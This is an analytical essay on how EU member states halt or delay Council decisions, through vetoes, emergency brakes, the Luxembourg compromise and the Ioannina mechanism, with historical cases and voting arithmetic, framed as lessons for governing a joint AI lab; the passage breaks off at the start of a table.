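# Emergency brakes, the Luxembourg compromise and the Ioannina mechanism: how EU states halt collective decisions, and what this suggests for a joint AI lab

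## How does the EU Council decide, and in what ways can a state stop it?

The 27 states of the European Union (EU) make much of their common law by majority vote, and a government that loses a vote still has to apply the new law. Since the 1960s the member states have agreed several rules and understandings that give some protection to states that risk being outvoted. An emergency brake is a treaty clause that lets one state suspend a majority decision and refer it to the national leaders. The Luxembourg compromise is a statement of January 1966 in which the six governments of the time recorded that they disagreed about whether a state could be outvoted when its very important interests were at stake. The Ioannina mechanism obliges ministers to keep discussing a decision when its opponents are close to having enough votes to block it.

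A joint AI lab would face a similar problem. Several states would own and govern this proposed laboratory together, and it would train frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. A government that contributes money, computing power and staff may want an assurance that it can stop work it considers dangerous, even if its partners disagree. The partners will want an assurance that one member cannot hold up the lab for reasons unrelated to danger. EU governments have bargained over such assurances for sixty years, leaving a long record of what they agreed, how often states used those agreements and how other states got round them.

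### From proposal to vote

The European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from any government, proposes nearly all EU laws. The Council, which consists of one minister from each member state, adopts them jointly with the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly. The European Council is a separate body that brings together the heads of state or government. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union (2016), it sets the general political direction, has no legislative function and decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise. A government that expects to lose a vote among ministers therefore gains a good deal if the matter moves to the European Council, where its own agreement is necessary.

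Suppose an EU directive (a law that each state carries out through its own legislation) requires police to let an arrested person speak to a lawyer within 24 hours, and the Commission proposes cutting the limit to six. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission sends the text to the Parliament and the Council, and each examines it. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points, and Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, handles the political ones. Representatives of the three institutions usually settle their differences in informal meetings called trilogues. The treaties allow up to three rounds of examination, called readings, with no time limit on the first. According to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws made this way pass by the end of the first reading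 or the beginning of the second. If the Parliament and the Council never agree on the same text, there is no new law and the 24-hour limit stays.

Only ministers can cast votes in the Council, though ambassadors may indicate beforehand how their ministers intend to vote. The state that holds the rotating presidency decides when to call the vote. Another minister or the Commission may ask for one, but a majority of the members must then support the request, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*. The presidency therefore largely controls the timing, and it mainly considers whether the opponents have enough states to block. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, a study of how ministers use the rule, describes the search for a blocking minority as the negotiators' main concern. It adds that once it is clear that none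 exists, the presidency moves to adopt the text, and ministers who have not got what they wanted tend to join the majority.

Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, examined more than 1,300 public votes in the Council between the entry into force of the Lisbon Treaty in December 2009 and September 2023. In almost 83% of them no state voted against, although a majority would have sufficed, and in 64% every state voted in favour. Four or more states rarely lost a vote together. France lost five times in the whole period, and the United Kingdom lost 167 times before it left. These counts cover only texts that reached a vote, so they cannot show how many proposals governments watered down or dropped because a blocking minority opposed them.

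### The arithmetic of a majority

The usual threshold in the Council is the qualified majority, which applies to about 80% of EU legislation. Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union sets two conditions, and a proposal has to meet both:

- At least 55% of the member states vote in favour. With 27 members that comes to 14.85, so 15 states.
- The states in favour represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

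A blocking minority is a group large enough to prevent this. Thirteen states can do it by number alone, since they leave only 14 on the other side. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures that apply in 2026. By those figures, the 13 smallest states could block a law even though they have less than 10% of the EU's people between them.

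The other way to block a proposal is by population. The EU has 452,162,974 inhabitants for voting purposes, and the states in favour must represent 65% of them, or 293,905,933. Opponents can therefore defeat a proposal if they represent more than 35% of the population, about 158.3 million people, and include at least four states. Germany (18.47%), France (15.18%) and Italy (13.19%) together hold 46.8%. If only these three vote against, the proposal still passes, although the other 24 states represent only about 53%, because under the treaty a qualified majority counts as reached whenever fewer than four states oppose. If Malta, with 0.13%, joins them, the proposal fails. The four-state minimum prevents three large countries from blocking a proposal alone, but it has little further effect because a large country can usually find a fourth.

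Von Ondarza and Stürzer report that many small and medium-sized members fear domination by Germany and France, which need only a few partners to block a decision, whereas Estonia or Ireland must find either large allies or a great many small ones. Several of these members will also never accept being outvoted on certain subjects, such as policy on Russia for the Baltic states and on Turkey for Greece and Cyprus. Unanimity gives each government the same legal weight, whatever its population.

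Two further rules protect the Commission's position. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who conducts the EU's foreign policy, the first condition rises to 72% of the states, or 20. Ministers must also be unanimous to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes, according to the Council of the European Union's *Unanimity*.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against under qualified majority voting, but it does not block an act that requires unanimity. For a qualified majority, the Council counts supporting votes as a share of all 27 states and of the whole EU population. A state that abstains stays in those totals without adding to the support, so the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* describes an abstention as counting as a vote against. When unanimity is required, Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the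 Functioning of the European Union (2016) allows the Council to adopt an act despite abstentions. A minister who dislikes such an act but does not want to be responsible for its failure can therefore abstain and let it through.

One more abstention could have blocked the signing of a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, in the vote of January 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that 21 states voted in favour, France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained. It put the supporters' share of the population at 68.8%; the Council's figures for 2026 give 68.6%. On those figures, an abstention by the Netherlands (4.02%) or Romania (4.21%) would have brought support below the required 65% and defeated the agreement without any additional votes against. Italy's position decided the outcome. The text had failed to reach a qualified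 majority in December 2025, and according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then offered budgetary and regulatory changes on agriculture to win Italy's support.

Even six states can fail to stop a decision if their combined population is too small. In December 2025 the Council voted on the Annual Solidarity Pool, a scheme for sharing the burden of migration. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal and Spain abstained. Together the six represent about 17% of the EU's population, and the decision passed.

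The Council still decides unanimously in fields that governments regard as sensitive, including the common foreign and security policy (CFSP), the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions* reported that the Commission, as part of its plans for a larger EU, has proposed qualified majority voting for sanctions and some steps in the accession of new members. For sanctions, it would use the "passerelle" clauses, which allow such a switch without a new treaty. Using a passerelle requires the agreement of every member state, so a state that wants to keep its veto can block the switch.

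### Five ways of resisting a decision

States can obstruct a Council decision in several ways under EU law and practice. These differ a good deal in their effect on the decision and in how many states it takes to use them, though governments and commentators often call any of them a veto.

| Way of resisting | What it does | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Defeats the proposal | One state under unanimity; a blocking minority under qualified majority | A vote against new sanctions |
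| Suspension with referral upwards | Stops the procedure and sends the matter to the European Council | One state, in a few sensitive fields | The emergency brake on criminal law |
| Duty to keep talking | Obliges the Council to look for a solution before it outvotes the opponents | A group of states too small to block | The Ioannina mechanism |
| Standing aside | Frees a state from a decision that the others adopt | One state or several | Constructive abstention in foreign policy |
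| Temporary exemption | Frees a state for a time from a rule already in force | A state that meets the conditions and obtains permission | The "emergency brake" offered to the United Kingdom in 2016 |

The Luxembourg compromise does not fit neatly into any row. It created no legal right to block a decision, but some governments later treated it as grounds for helping a state that invoked a vital interest. When enough of them did so, that state effectively had a veto.

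A qualified majority can adopt the proposal on access to a lawyer, so no single state has a veto. If a blocking minority votes against it, the proposal fails and the 24-hour limit stays. The Commission can then propose a softer text, such as one with a twelve-hour limit, but the old directive continues to bind every state until the Council and the Parliament adopt a new text.

Suppose the opponents have no blocking minority, and one of them thinks the six-hour limit would disrupt its police and courts. Article 82(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2020) lets a Council member ask for referral to the European Council if it considers that a draft directive of this kind would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system". The legislative procedure then stops. If the leaders reach a consensus within four months, they return the draft to the Council and the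 procedure resumes. If they disagree, a group of at least nine states may go ahead among themselves. During the suspension, the 24-hour limit applies everywhere, including in the states that were ready to vote for six. EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* lists brakes in two other fields, social security and foreign policy.

A group of opponents can also invoke the Ioannina mechanism. Under Council Decision 2009/857/EC, ministers must then discuss the matter and do all in their power to find a satisfactory solution "within a reasonable time", without missing any deadline set by EU law. The supporters of the six-hour limit keep their majority and can eventually use it, but the police still have 24 hours while the talks last.

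A veto, a suspension and a duty to keep talking all help preserve existing law. A government can use them to block or delay a change, but not to repeal an existing directive, which requires a majority. Acts with an expiry date are the exception. EU sanctions, for instance, lapse unless the Council renews them, so a state can end them by vetoing the renewal.

When a state stands aside instead of blocking a decision, the decision still takes effect for the others. If nine or more states adopt the six-hour limit through enhanced cooperation, the procedure for laws that bind only the participants, police in those states must meet the new limit and police elsewhere keep the old one. In foreign policy, a state can stand aside through constructive abstention, which means abstaining and adding a formal declaration under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union. The state then need not apply the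 decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must refrain from action that would impede it. The decision fails if the states making such declarations amount to at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population.

A temporary exemption, unlike a brake on a draft, applies to a rule that is already law. Suppose the directive contained an emergency clause, and a state with overcrowded police stations got permission to take 48 hours instead of 24 for one year. This would relax the existing law in that state for that year, without blocking or delaying any proposal. The "emergency brake" offered to the United Kingdom in 2016 was an exemption of this type. It concerned in-work benefits for newly arrived workers from other EU countries, who were entitled to equal treatment under existing EU law. A state can pull the brake on a draft criminal law based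 only on its own judgement that the draft would do harm, but a state seeking an exemption has to persuade others first, and the rule binds it until they agree.

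## What was the Luxembourg compromise, and when was it used?

The Luxembourg compromise ended a crisis in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, which then had six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the Community, gave them twelve years from 1958 to build a common market, in three four-year stages. At first, ministers made many decisions unanimously. From 1 January 1966, when the third stage began, they were to decide by majority on subjects such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital.

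Each minister's vote was weighted according to the size of the country. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority required 12 of these 17 votes. The other five states could outvote France by 13 to four. Even if Luxembourg sided with France, the remaining four would still have the 12 votes they needed.

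President Charles de Gaulle did not accept that a foreign majority could compel an unwilling nation. He also worried that a majority might undo the common agricultural policy, the Community's system of farm support, which France had with great difficulty persuaded its partners to accept.

### The farm finance dispute and the empty chair

In March 1965 the Commission made three linked proposals, as van Middelaar (2008) recounts in *Spanning the River*, a history of the crisis. A European fund would gradually take over all payments to farmers. Import duties would go straight into the Community's budget. The European Parliament, then an assembly of national parliamentarians, would gain a decisive say over Community spending. With the Commission's backing, it would be able to amend the budget against the wishes of up to four of the six governments.

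France wanted only the new farm fund. Italy, Germany and the Netherlands insisted on discussing all three proposals together, partly because their parliaments were pressing for more control over Community spending. The arrangement for farm finance expired at the end of June, while France held the presidency. In the early hours of 1 July 1965 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, ended the talks without an agreement. Within days de Gaulle recalled France's representatives from Brussels, and French ministers stopped attending the Council. Historians call this boycott the "empty chair" crisis.

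Van Middelaar thinks that de Gaulle wanted a rupture and that his real aim was to prevent the move to majority voting. The evidence is fairly strong. Couve de Murville later recalled that he and de Gaulle had discussed a month beforehand how to profit from the coming collision, and de Gaulle privately described the farm dispute as an unexpected pretext. In October, Couve de Murville told the French parliament that a farm settlement would no longer be enough and that France wanted a general revision of the treaty.

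The other five governments went on meeting as the Council and declared their meetings valid. They avoided major decisions, and France approved in writing the decisions they did take. They also signed a secret declaration that the treaty would not change, and showed it to the French. Meanwhile, the largest French farmers' federation feared for its members' subsidies and urged them to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election of December 1965. He won only 44% in the first round. Before the second round, which he won, he let the other five know that France would come to talks.

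### Two readings in one text

The six foreign ministers met in Luxembourg twice in January 1966. France asked for a guarantee that a state would never be outvoted on a matter of vital national importance. The other five refused to sign anything that contradicted the treaty, although they too wanted to settle sensitive matters by agreement. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian minister, proposed that ministers negotiate for at most three rounds before a vote, but his French counterpart, Couve de Murville, rejected any such limit.

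The statement the governments finally issued applies to decisions the Council may take by majority on a Commission proposal. If "very important interests" of one or more states are at stake, the Council's members will try "within a reasonable time" to find solutions they can all adopt. France and the other governments accepted this commitment but could not agree on what would happen if they found no such solution.

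| | The five other governments | France |
|---|---|---|
| How long ministers must talk | For a reasonable time | "Until unanimous agreement is reached" |
| What follows if they still disagree | The Council may vote, as the treaty provides | The Council may not vote |
| What the objecting state gains | A delay | A veto |

The ministers recorded this disagreement in the statement and added that it need not prevent the Community from resuming its normal work. France returned to the Council. The other five governments told their parliaments that the treaty was intact, and de Gaulle told his government that France would remain sovereign.

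CVCE notes that the ministers did not define a vital interest or provide for arbitration if states disagreed about whether one was at stake. Each government could therefore decide this for itself, at least until the others stopped accepting its claims.

### Why it had no settled legal force

Only a treaty amendment could change the treaty's voting rules. In *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities*, Deniau (1984), a French member of parliament and legal adviser, therefore described the Luxembourg statement as a kind of gentleman's agreement. He added that the French paragraph was a unilateral declaration and did not really amount to a reservation, a state's formal exclusion of part of a treaty under international law. According to Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise*, neither the Commission nor the European Court of Justice ever recognised the compromise.

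Some scholars nevertheless think that practice turned the compromise into a rule. When France first claimed that a majority decision threatened a vital interest, the other five governments gave way. Van Middelaar argues that this precedent made the veto a constitutional convention, a rule that politicians treat as binding although no court enforces it. The five had agreed among themselves never to rely on the compromise, but they soon did. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, a research project of the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, describes the compromise's status as still open to debate, with international law, European law and custom among the possibilities. *Informal Decision Making in the European Community under the Luxembourg Compromise* (2025), a book based on archives in several countries, treats it as "soft law" that the states never codified.

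The legal uncertainty mattered less because the five had no good way to enforce their own reading. They could have outvoted France and then sued it for refusing to apply the decision. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission at the time, later called this conceivable but absurd, since it would have broken up the Community. The Community had no police or officials of its own to carry out a farm price decision in France against the French government's will.

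Governments soon went beyond what even France had claimed in 1966. Deniau writes that states blocked majority decisions "at every other opportunity", even when no important interest was involved. At a summit in Paris in December 1974, national leaders tried to curb this habit by agreeing to stop making every decision depend on unanimous consent, but they left open what each of them thought about the compromise itself. The French president said on the same day that states would keep the right to invoke a national interest when they had real grounds. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, assured the House of Commons that no state would have to set aside an important national interest because of a majority vote. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, found no significant effect of the summit on how the Council worked. They also doubt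 that the compromise had paralysed the Council.

### How often states have invoked it

Nobody has a complete count of how often states have used the compromise. Hansard (1999), the official report of the UK Parliament, records that a member of the House of Lords asked for one that year, along with the issues involved. The government answered that neither it nor the Council secretariat kept formal records. The government could list only the UK's own invocations, in July 1978 and May 1982.

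Even with better records, people would disagree about which occasions count as uses of the compromise. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in June 1982 that the Council had often put off a majority decision because one or more states opposed it. He could not clearly separate the occasions when a state formally invoked the compromise from those when ministers tacitly applied it (Hansard, 1982).

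Anthony Teasdale gave the best-known estimate in a 1993 article, which Golub and Ovádek quote. He thought states had invoked the compromise "perhaps only 10 times in the 15 years after 1966", a period that ends before the two most important cases of the 1980s. Figures for majority votes held in those years are no more reliable. Jean De Ruyt, a Belgian diplomat, put them at between six and ten from 1966 to 1974, about 35 from 1975 to 1979 and about 90 from 1980 to 1984. A former head of the Council's legal service remembered about ten votes in 1980, yet the Commission had reported that majority voting was already "standard practice" by 1977. Golub and Ovádek point out that these accounts contradict one another and that De Ruyt joined Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, only in 1982.

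Thomas Beukers examined individual cases in his 2011 doctoral thesis. *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (Reestman and Beukers, 2017), an editorial in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, draws on that thesis for several disputes after 1987. The table combines their cases with those in van Middelaar's history and in Hansard. It includes threats and soundings as well as formal invocations, but these sources surely miss some cases. "Not named" means that the sources do not identify the issue or the allies.

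| Date | State and issue | Who supported it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1978 | UK; issue not named | Not named | Not named |
| May 1982 | UK; farm prices, linked to its budget contribution | Denmark and Greece; France and Ireland refused | The majority adopted the prices |
| 1985 | Germany; farm prices | Not named | Germany blocked the decision |
| 1992–93 | UK; directives on parental leave and working hours | Not named | The UK considered a veto, then went to court instead |
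| 1993 | France; a European position in trade talks with the United States | Not named | France publicly threatened a veto |
| 1999 | UK; artists' resale rights | Not named | The UK blocked the directive |
| 1999 | Spain; air safety directive | France and the UK | The allies backed Spain's opposition |
| 2005 | Poland; reform of the sugar market | Not named | Strong opposition, but no confirmed veto |
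| June 2014 | UK; Jean-Claude Juncker as Commission president | France refused | The sounding failed and Juncker took office |

The 1999 entry on artists' resale rights, which give artists a share of the price when someone resells their work, shows the problem of defining an invocation of the compromise. On 26 July 1999 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told the Commons that the UK had invoked the compromise only in 1978 and 1982 (Hansard, 1999). Either the UK blocked the resale rights directive later that year, or his government did not count what it had done as an invocation.

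### The farm price vote of May 1982

By 1982 the Community had ten members, and the UK was demanding a larger budget rebate than its partners had offered. Meanwhile, the agriculture ministers were setting farm prices for the coming year, which the treaty allowed them to do by qualified majority. Peter Walker, the British agriculture minister, told the Commons that the ministers had met eight times about prices since January (Hansard, 1982).

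By 11 May every other government had dropped its objections to the farm price package. According to his statement in Hansard (1982), Walker kept some specific objections and a reservation on the whole package, which the UK would not accept until its partners had settled the budget. He expected the Luxembourg compromise to protect this position, because British ministers believed the Council would not vote while a government insisted that a very important interest was at stake.

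On 18 May the Belgian minister who chaired the Council called a vote anyway. Only Denmark and Greece supported the UK's claim that it could block the decision. Deniau gives the voting weights of the time, which show how narrow the result was:

- A qualified majority required 45 votes out of 63.
- The UK had 10 votes, Greece 5 and Denmark 3, or 18 together.
- The other seven states had exactly 45.

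The decision would have failed if any one of the seven had refused to vote for the prices, even Luxembourg with its two votes. The UK lost because states that believed in the national veto declined to help it this time.

According to Reestman and Beukers, France and Ireland withheld their support because the British interest had nothing to do with the substance of the decision. The UK was using farm prices, which its partners urgently wanted to settle, to obtain money in a separate negotiation. France and Italy stated in the minutes that the compromise had never been meant to let one state paralyse the Community's normal functioning. The French foreign minister added that it should not apply to measures that merely implemented existing policy.

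Walker's specific objections suggest that Deniau and van Middelaar both oversimplify slightly when they write that the UK had no quarrel with the prices themselves. But he had openly tied his overall reservation to the budget, so his partners had good reason to think that better farm prices would not have satisfied him.

British officials were shocked. UKREP Brussels (1982), the UK's mission to the Community, told London in one telegram that the procedure was "quite without precedent in the Agriculture Council" and in another described "scenes of bitter recrimination". Three days later, Hurd complained to the Commons that the other members had set the compromise aside, and that a rule could not benefit only some members (Hansard, 1982).

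He was complaining about a real change. Under the French reading of 1966, a government decided for itself whether its interest was important enough, and the others had to keep talking. In 1982 the other governments judged the British claim themselves and rejected it. The compromise survived, and several of them reaffirmed it after the vote, but from then on a state had to convince at least some of its partners that its interest was both serious and relevant to the decision.

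In 1985, Germany used the Luxembourg compromise to stop a decision on farm prices. Unlike the UK, it objected to the prices themselves. German governments had always opposed the veto in principle, but Germany asked its partners to continue the discussion until they reached unanimous agreement, which was the position France had taken in 1966.

### The veto as a loan of votes

France's attitude had begun to change by then. In May 1984 President François Mitterrand told the European Parliament that the Community could not work under the rules of the old Polish Diet, where any member could block a decision. He wanted to limit the veto to specific cases. The Single European Act, a treaty that came into force in 1987, extended majority voting to most of the laws needed for a single European market, and ministers began to decide by majority vote. Reestman and Beukers argue that the veto survived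 in a much narrower form, as an informal commitment among a few states to support each other. They call this the "Luxembourg veto".

The Luxembourg compromise works through the ordinary voting rules. A state facing defeat on a proposal tells its partners that a vital interest is at stake. Those that accept the claim withhold their votes, even if they have no objection to the proposal or like it. If enough do so, they and the first state form a blocking minority, and the proposal fails. No court has to recognise the veto, because each state is free to vote as it likes.

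The group has included France, the UK, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece. A state that lends its vote may help block a proposal it wanted, but it can hope for the same help when its own vital interest is at stake. Every member has a reason to be selective, because states that lent their votes whenever a partner asked would often defeat laws they wanted.

The UK ran into these limits again in June 2014. The European Council can nominate the Commission president by qualified majority, and Prime Minister David Cameron knew he was about to lose the vote on Juncker. He sounded out other governments about blocking the nomination by invoking a vital interest. President François Hollande answered that France had inherited a veto from the Luxembourg compromise, but that it was for choices that determine a country's future. He did not consider the choice of a Commission president one of them.

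When the UK left the EU in 2020, the group lost one of its two central members and a large block of votes. France, Spain, Greece, Denmark and Ireland together represent roughly 31% of the EU's population, according to the Council's figures for 2026. Blocking a law requires more than 35%, so even all five together would need at least one other sizeable ally.

### Whether the veto survives

Rudolf Streinz, a German law professor who wrote a book on the compromise in 1984, considers it obsolete. In the 2016 edition of his textbook on European law, he argues that the treaties have absorbed it. A state that fears being outvoted can now use the emergency brakes on social security and criminal law, or join others in invoking the Ioannina mechanism. These devices have defined conditions and procedures, which the compromise never had.

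Van Middelaar reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He thinks that from 1987 all the member states gradually accepted that their partners could outvote them on important matters. France and the UK still talked about the veto at home, but feared that using it would do them more harm than good. The UK's decision to fight the two social policy directives in court supports this. He dates the end of the period to 29 March 1994, when the foreign ministers met in Ioannina in Greece. They argued about how many votes a minority should need to block a decision, and van Middelaar infers that they had all accepted majority voting by then.

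British ministers still spoke of the compromise as available. Two weeks after the Ioannina meeting, one told the Commons that Britain could invoke it if the UK risked defeat on a very important national interest, and that the Council would then continue its discussion until every state could accept a solution (Hansard, 1994). Prime Minister John Major said the UK could fall back on the compromise if the other states broke the promises they had made at Ioannina (John Major Archive). Van Middelaar would probably regard such assurances as meant for voters at home. They are weak evidence of what other governments would have done if the UK had asked for their help.

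The disputes of 1999 are harder to reconcile with his account. If Reestman and Beukers are right, the UK blocked one directive, and France and the UK supported Spain in opposing another, twelve years after the Single European Act came into force. Their editorial presents the narrower veto as a return to the original text, which concerned only very important interests. They also doubt that any treaty change could remove it. EU institutions depend on national governments to apply their decisions and defend them to voters, so a determined government that is outvoted may not carry out the decision. They cite the vote of September 2015 on relocating refugees, after which the leaders of Hungary and Slovakia, two of the outvoted states, refused to apply the decision. None of the outvoted states tried to use the Luxembourg veto, however, so the episode is better evidence of why the veto arose than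 of whether it still works.

The German Federal Constitutional Court unexpectedly referred to the compromise in June 2016, in the *Gauweiler* case on a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The court held that the German government and parliament must protect citizens against EU acts that exceed the EU's powers or violate Germany's constitutional identity. It listed votes in EU institutions, vetoes and "an appeal to the Luxembourg Compromise" among the means available to the government, citing Streinz's 1984 book. Matthias Ruffert, another German law professor, mocked the passage and called the compromise a Eurosceptic fossil with no legal significance.

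Reestman and Beukers think the court had the French reading in mind, because further talks would be pointless if the constitution forbade Germany to accept the act. But a German court cannot oblige other governments to vote with Germany. The judgment may give a future German government a reason to ask for their support and help it persuade them that it cannot carry out the act.

Judging by these cases, the veto was still usable in 1999, and in 2014 a French president still spoke of it as something France had. There is no later record of a state using it successfully. When France lost the Mercosur vote in January 2026, only Ireland among its old allies in the group voted with it.

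## How does the Ioannina mechanism delay a decision that has its majority?

Governments have twice written rules obliging the Council to keep talking to opponents who fall just short of a blocking minority, first in 1994 to satisfy the UK and Spain, then in 2007 to satisfy Poland.

### The dispute over 23 votes

At the start of 1994 the EU's twelve members had 76 weighted votes between them. A decision needed 54, so 23 votes against could block it. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Norway were due to join in January 1995 and would bring 14 more votes. Most governments wanted to raise both thresholds roughly in proportion, to 64 votes out of 90 for a majority and 27 for a blocking minority. Vignes (1994), in *How to calculate qualified-majority voting*, reports that the UK insisted on keeping the blocking minority at 23, with some support from Spain and, briefly, Italy.

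The four-vote rise in the blocking threshold, from 23 to 27, mattered to the larger states. The UK, Germany, France and Italy had ten votes each. At 23, two of them could block a decision with the help of Denmark or Ireland, which had three votes each. At 27, they would need Spain, with its eight votes, or at least two smaller states. Spain could block with one large state and either Portugal or Greece (five votes each) at 23, but not at 27.

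The voting figures were part of the accession treaty, which every existing member had to ratify, so the UK could have held up the enlargement without the Luxembourg compromise. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1994) that the compromise did not apply, since it concerns only decisions the Council may take by majority. The European Parliament, which also had to consent to the enlargement, said it would refuse if the UK got its way.

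At Ioannina in March 1994, the foreign ministers agreed to raise the blocking minority to 27 votes. But if opponents with 23 to 26 votes said they intended to oppose a decision, the Council would do all in its power to find, within a reasonable time, a solution that could attract at least 68 votes. The UK had wanted to make a majority of 68 compulsory, but the Council now only had to try for it. European Voice (1995), a Brussels weekly, described the deal as an honourable retreat for Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, whom Prime Minister John Major had sent to defend the figure of 23. Norway then decided against membership, which reduced the total to 87 votes. In the EU of fifteen members, 26 votes could block a decision, and opponents with 23 to 25 could ask for more talks, which aimed at a text with at least 65 votes.

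The Ioannina mechanism bears only a limited resemblance to the Luxembourg compromise, although *Crocodile*, a federalist newsletter, greeted it as *The new « Luxembourg compromise »* (1994). Opponents did not have to claim that a very important interest was at stake, and the Council did not have to reach unanimity. The governments also put the rule into a formal Council decision, according to Vignes to avoid the criticism lawyers had made of the Luxembourg text. He noted that the decision did not specify how long the talks could last.

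### The farm aid vote of October 1995

On 24 and 25 October 1995, the agriculture ministers discussed a scheme, requested by France, to let governments compensate farmers who had lost income because other members' currencies had fallen. The UK, Italy and Sweden opposed it, with 24 votes between them. Portugal had at first supported their demand for stricter conditions, and its five votes would have given them a blocking minority.

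Douglas Hogg, the British minister, described what followed in an answer to Parliament two days later (Hansard, 1995). He had invoked the Ioannina decision, so the Council had to seek a text with at least 65 votes. The Commission then amended its proposal so that governments would have to reduce or cancel the payments if the currency movements reversed. Sweden switched to voting in favour, the UK abstained and Italy voted against. The amended proposal received 67 votes, two more than the Council had to seek, and the Council adopted the scheme at the same meeting. The delay therefore lasted about a day at most.

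People at the meeting disagreed about whether this had been worthwhile. Hogg called the amendment a significant improvement, though he had wanted more. Officials told European Voice that it was mainly cosmetic, because the Commission would have prevented overpayment anyway. The French minister, Philippe Vasseur, complained that he had thought the mechanism was for matters of general importance, though the 1994 text set no such limit. Hogg gained a written safeguard and a little time, but his request annoyed several colleagues.

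Later accounts contradict this record:

- Richard Corbett, a British member of the European Parliament, said in 2003 that no state had invoked the compromise to block a decision, according to Agence Europe (2003).
- Jo Leinen, a German member, said in 2007 that it had "never been used", as Taylor (2007), in *The reform treaty*, reports.
- Taylor himself mentions two failed attempts, one by Spain and one by Hogg during the crisis over BSE, a cattle disease.
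- DW's *The Ioannina Compromise* (2007) cites experts who knew of a single failed attempt, over Portuguese sardines.

The documents from 1995 are better evidence than these recollections. In his answer, Hogg named the decision he invoked and gave the votes. The European Parliament's record of the regulation, *National aid granted in compensation for losses of agricultural income*, confirms that ministers referred to the compromise, and European Voice reported at the time that this was the first invocation. Corbett's statement is compatible with this evidence, since Hogg delayed the decision but did not block it. Leinen's statement is wrong unless he meant the same thing.

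Taylor probably misdated the farm aid vote. The EU banned exports of British beef around March 1996, about five months after Hogg invoked the mechanism, according to Major's statement to the Commons in the John Major Archive. No known record shows a second attempt by Hogg. The Spanish attempt and the sardine case may be the same event. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, lists a Council discussion of tinned sardines on 31 October 1995, during talks on an agreement with Morocco, but the entry does not mention Ioannina. The 1994 version of the mechanism therefore has one confirmed use and perhaps one attempt that the other states rejected.

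The record of invocations may be incomplete. When a member of Parliament asked in 2015 how often states had invoked the 1994 decision, the British government answered that it kept no central record (Lidington, 2015, *EU Law*). There is no known invocation of the present version, which took effect in November 2014.

### Poland's demand in 2007

The 1994 rule lapsed in 2004, when ten countries joined the EU and the Treaty of Nice introduced new voting weights. Nice gave Poland 27 votes, only two fewer than Germany, which had more than twice as many people. The plan to replace these weights with population shares would widen that gap. Real Instituto Elcano's *Poland and Voting in the Council* identifies Poland's key concern as its voting power relative to Germany.

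In 2003, Corbett had suggested a compromise in which the EU would adopt the new system, but any state could ask to postpone a decision for further discussion if it would have failed under the old weights. The draft constitution of 2004 included a revised Ioannina mechanism, which opponents could use once they had 75% of what they needed for a blocking minority. The constitution never came into force, and the argument resumed when states negotiated its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty.

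At the June 2007 summit, Poland demanded that each state's voting weight be proportional to the square root of its population. On the population figures of the time, this would have given Germany about one and a half times Poland's weight, compared with more than twice under the planned population rule. Chancellor Angela Merkel threatened to start drafting the treaty without Poland's agreement. The Polish government then accepted the population rule in return for a delay until 2014. Until March 2017, any state could still ask for the Nice rules to apply to a particular vote. At around 3.30 in the morning, according to Taylor, the Poles also asked for better terms on Ioannina. The leaders agreed to lower the trigger from 75% to 55%, starting in 2017.

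Less than a week later the Polish prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, claimed that the mechanism would let states delay a decision for two years. The Portuguese prime minister and the president of the Commission replied that there had been a misunderstanding. Officials who attended the last stage of the talks told Taylor that nobody had mentioned two years to the Poles. DW reported that by October Poland was still asking for two years and also wanted the mechanism to have legal force.

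Poland won legal force for the mechanism but not the two-year delay. A declaration attached to the treaty, in European Union (2007), set out the text of a Council decision and committed the Council to adopting it on the day of signature, 13 December 2007. The decision kept the phrase "within a reasonable time". One senior diplomat told Taylor that the purpose was to "provide psychological reassurance and build confidence" before the new voting system began, and most of those involved expected states to use the mechanism rarely, if at all.

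### What the present rule requires

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009) applies when the Council is about to adopt an act by qualified majority and enough members indicate their opposition. "Enough" means at least 55% of either the population or the number of states necessary to form a blocking minority. Meeting one of these conditions is sufficient, and each is a percentage of another percentage:

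- **Population.** Opponents need more than 35% of the EU's population to block, and 55% of 35% is 19.25%. On the Council's figures for 2026, that is about 87 million people.
- **Number of states.** Thirteen states can block by number alone, and 55% of 13 is 7.15. Since there are no fractions of a state, opponents need eight.

| Period | Needed to block | Needed to ask for more talks | Aim of the talks |
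|---|---|---|---|
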